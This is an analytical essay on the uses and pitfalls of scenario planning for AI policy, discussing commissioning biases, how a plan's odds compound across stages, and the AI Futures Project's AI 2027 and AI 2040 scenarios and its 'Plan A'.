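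The rejected idea still caught on. Over the following years the centre formed partnerships with industry, appointed a chief technologist and adopted some of the scenarios' vocabulary. In 2020, a private company flew astronauts to the space station. A scenario may therefore prepare an organisation even if its leaders dismiss it. But this is one case, told partly by someone who had spent more than three decades at NASA, and the centre might have needed those partnerships anyway once private companies could fly people.

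In the same journal issue, researchers studied how 24 large Australian companies used climate scenarios. Most companies gave little detail about how they built the scenarios or used them in their strategy, and only some showed concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. The researchers found that many companies treated the work as box-ticking. Governments could have the same problem if they required every department to test its policies against an AI scenario, because officials could write up the test without changing the policy.

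Chermack and colleagues, who specialise in scenario planning, write of its "proven advantages". Their examples are better evidence that it can influence an organisation than that it usually improves results.

### Biases in commissioning and reading

A government can bias a set of scenarios by the way it requests them. Montgomery and Nelson point out that agencies often ask for scenarios about a particular threat. The writers produce vivid stories about it, and officials start to think it more likely and give less attention to threats that nobody asked about. Even when officials receive several scenarios, they may anchor on one and use it as the starting point for all their later estimates.

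Officials also prefer scenarios that match what they already believe. A defence ministry may more readily accept a scenario about an AI attack by a foreign rival than one about an accident at a domestic company, because it has spent decades preparing for foreign attacks. The most frightening scenarios also make people stop asking how likely they are. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the "one percent doctrine" of the years before the Iraq war, under which officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty.

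Montgomery and Nelson advise agencies to commission varied scenarios, including ordinary ones, and to involve people who know the technology. They also advise writers to change as little about the world as possible and avoid heroic assumptions. This is generally good advice, but their examples of heroic assumptions in 2020 included the idea that humanity would soon reach the "singularity". In 2026, a Senate subcommittee heard testimony about AI systems that build their successors. Keeping scenarios close to present capabilities guards against fantasy, but it could also have stopped governments from preparing for rapid progress in AI.

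### How the odds multiply

A long plan can fail even if every stage looks likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has seven stages and each has an 80% chance of success, regardless of how the others go. The chance that all seven succeed is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. Readers who judge the stages one at a time may think the whole plan has about an 80% chance.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the same conditions help every stage. For example, political support for the plan might be equally likely to be strong or weak, with each stage succeeding 95% of the time under strong support and 65% under weak support. Each stage still succeeds 80% of the time on average, but all seven succeed about 70% of the time with strong support and 5% with weak support, or about 37% overall.

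Fallbacks help too. If fallbacks rescue half of the stages that would otherwise fail, each stage's chance of success rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance that a plan with seven independent stages succeeds rises to 48%.

| Assumption | Chance that all seven stages succeed |
|---|---|
| Stages are independent | 21% |
| Strong or weak support affects every stage | 37% |
| Stages are independent, and fallbacks rescue half of failures | 48% |
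| Support affects every stage, and fallbacks rescue half of failures | 55% |

The last figure is slightly optimistic, since weak support would probably undermine the fallbacks as well. Success at one stage can also make the next one harder. Under Plan A, for example, successful scaling produces a huge stock of chips, which would make a later collapse more dangerous. If every stage had this effect, the overall chance could fall below 21%.

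A planner can't raise the 21% figure simply by pointing out that the stages are related. If 80% is already the chance that a stage succeeds *given that all the earlier ones have*, then 21% is correct whether or not the stages are related. Planners should therefore say whether each estimate assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

Many fallbacks make a plan's failure less harmful rather than getting the plan back on course. With a 21% chance of success, making a successful outcome 10 points better raises the plan's average result by about 2 points, while making a failure 10 points better raises it by about 8. Most of the gains for a plan like this would therefore come from improving what happens when it fails, although readers naturally concentrate on the ending in which everything works.

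### Costs that the scenario writers admit

The AI Futures Project names four drawbacks of writing policy as a scenario. Readers get stuck on details, busy officials don't have time for the whole story, authors become too confident, and everyone may anchor on a single future.

Details cause problems because a story has to follow one course of events. The project notes that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Readers can't tell which details the authors believe or which ones the argument needs, so they may dispute details that don't matter. To address this, the project puts the uncertainty in supplements, expandable boxes and footnotes.

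That remedy didn't work very well for the date in *AI 2027*, since a year in a title is easier to remember than a footnote. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add a note near the top reminding readers that 2027 was only the single most likely year. When they later published longer timelines, Antena 3 ran a headline saying that the end was coming later than expected.

For officials with little time, the project recommends a short list of the main ideas. The complete *AI 2027* is about 50 pages long, and Semafor warned that *AI 2040* was "not light reading". The one-page summary the project added in September should help, but most of the reasoning that makes a scenario useful won't fit on one page.

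Authors who have worked out much of a scenario in detail can become overconfident because they forget the parts they skipped. The project relies on outside reviewers to find these gaps, and thinks abstract arguments leave even more confusion. That may be right, but reviewers who accept the main premise could miss the same gaps as the authors.

The AI Futures Project considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk. To counter it, the project suggests choosing policies that would work in many futures and writing many scenarios with different starting conditions. But after a year's work on *AI 2040*, it was unsure whether to start another scenario because "these megaprojects take so much time". It would probably learn more about its anchoring from ten short scenarios by people who disagree with it than from a third long one of its own. It did plan to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the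 best alternatives to *AI 2027*.

### Whether stories about a race encourage racing

A scenario can help cause what it describes. If American officials read a scenario in which China races to build superintelligence, they may speed up their own programme. If Chinese officials respond by doing the same, the Americans may take that as proof that the scenario was right.

Something similar may have happened with nuclear weapons. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise encouraged governments to keep missiles ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. Many AI scenarios and exercises likewise begin with China a few months behind or with a stolen model. Planners who prepare only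 for those situations may neglect ways to avoid a race.

Richard Ngo has criticized the AI Futures Project over this danger, and Kokotajlo partly accepts the criticism. By Kokotajlo's account, Ngo would rather challenge the whole idea of a race. A country can't win in any useful sense if it loses control of the AI in the end. Gallego challenged the idea differently at the hearing, with a question suggesting that Beijing has its own reasons to restrain AI.

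The project can fairly reply that US officials believed they were in a race with China long before *AI 2027* came out. The US government restricted chip sales to China in 2022, three years earlier. The scenario's race ending also gives readers little reason to compete, since nearly everyone dies. But Vance's answer to Douthat suggests that a reader can be worried by that ending and still see China as a reason not to stop.

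Researchers could test whether opening a scenario with a close race makes officials more likely to reject a pause in AI development. They could give one group of officials a scenario with that opening and another group the same scenario without it, then ask both what they would do. If the first group were much more likely to reject a pause, scenario writers would have good reason to change their openings.

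Scenarios can also prevent what they describe. If governments stopped the AI race because of *AI 2027*, its race ending wouldn't come true. Critics could then call it a failed prediction and supporters could say it had prevented a disaster, but the outcome alone wouldn't show who was right.

### Advocacy, and plans for the next crisis

*AI 2027* said it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and aimed at accurate prediction. *AI 2040*, from the same team, openly recommends a policy. A critic can reasonably call *AI 2040* advocacy, since the people who want the plan also decide how well it works in the story.

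Kokotajlo told Semafor that *AI 2040* was meant as careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more skilful people would make a compelling version. He told Lawfare that the scenario was a way to present the group's recommendations. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander was less restrained, asking what it would take for the response to AI to rank with the American Revolution and D-Day. Careful analysis can also be advocacy, so readers should check the scenario's assumptions as they would any other proposal's.

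Alexander reports a better defence, that Plan A is meant as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where it leads and whether that outcome is at least as good as Plan A's. This is useful for comparing complete strategies, but less fair to a small policy whose supporters claim only that it would reduce one risk. It also favours whoever has written the most attractive ending.

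Another reason to write the plan now is that officials may need it in a hurry. Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point. He hopes ideas like Plan A will already be part of the public debate by then, tportal reports. The economist Milton Friedman made the general argument in 1982, writing that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around.

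The attacks of 2001 support this, but they also show the danger. Officials who had long wanted to remove Saddam Hussein soon proposed action against Iraq, which hadn't carried out the attacks. People who have a plan ready gain influence in a crisis, even if the plan doesn't fit it. If an AI-designed virus escaped from a small laboratory, a president might propose a treaty on large data centres because someone had already written one.

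After the Hugging Face attack, lawmakers had Plan A available but chose liability and kill switches instead. Those are easier to explain, and Congress could pass them without China's agreement. If the AI Futures Project wants a president to use its ideas in the next crisis, it will probably need to have bills ready for the parts that would make sense on their own, such as publishing incident reports or starting work on verification equipment.
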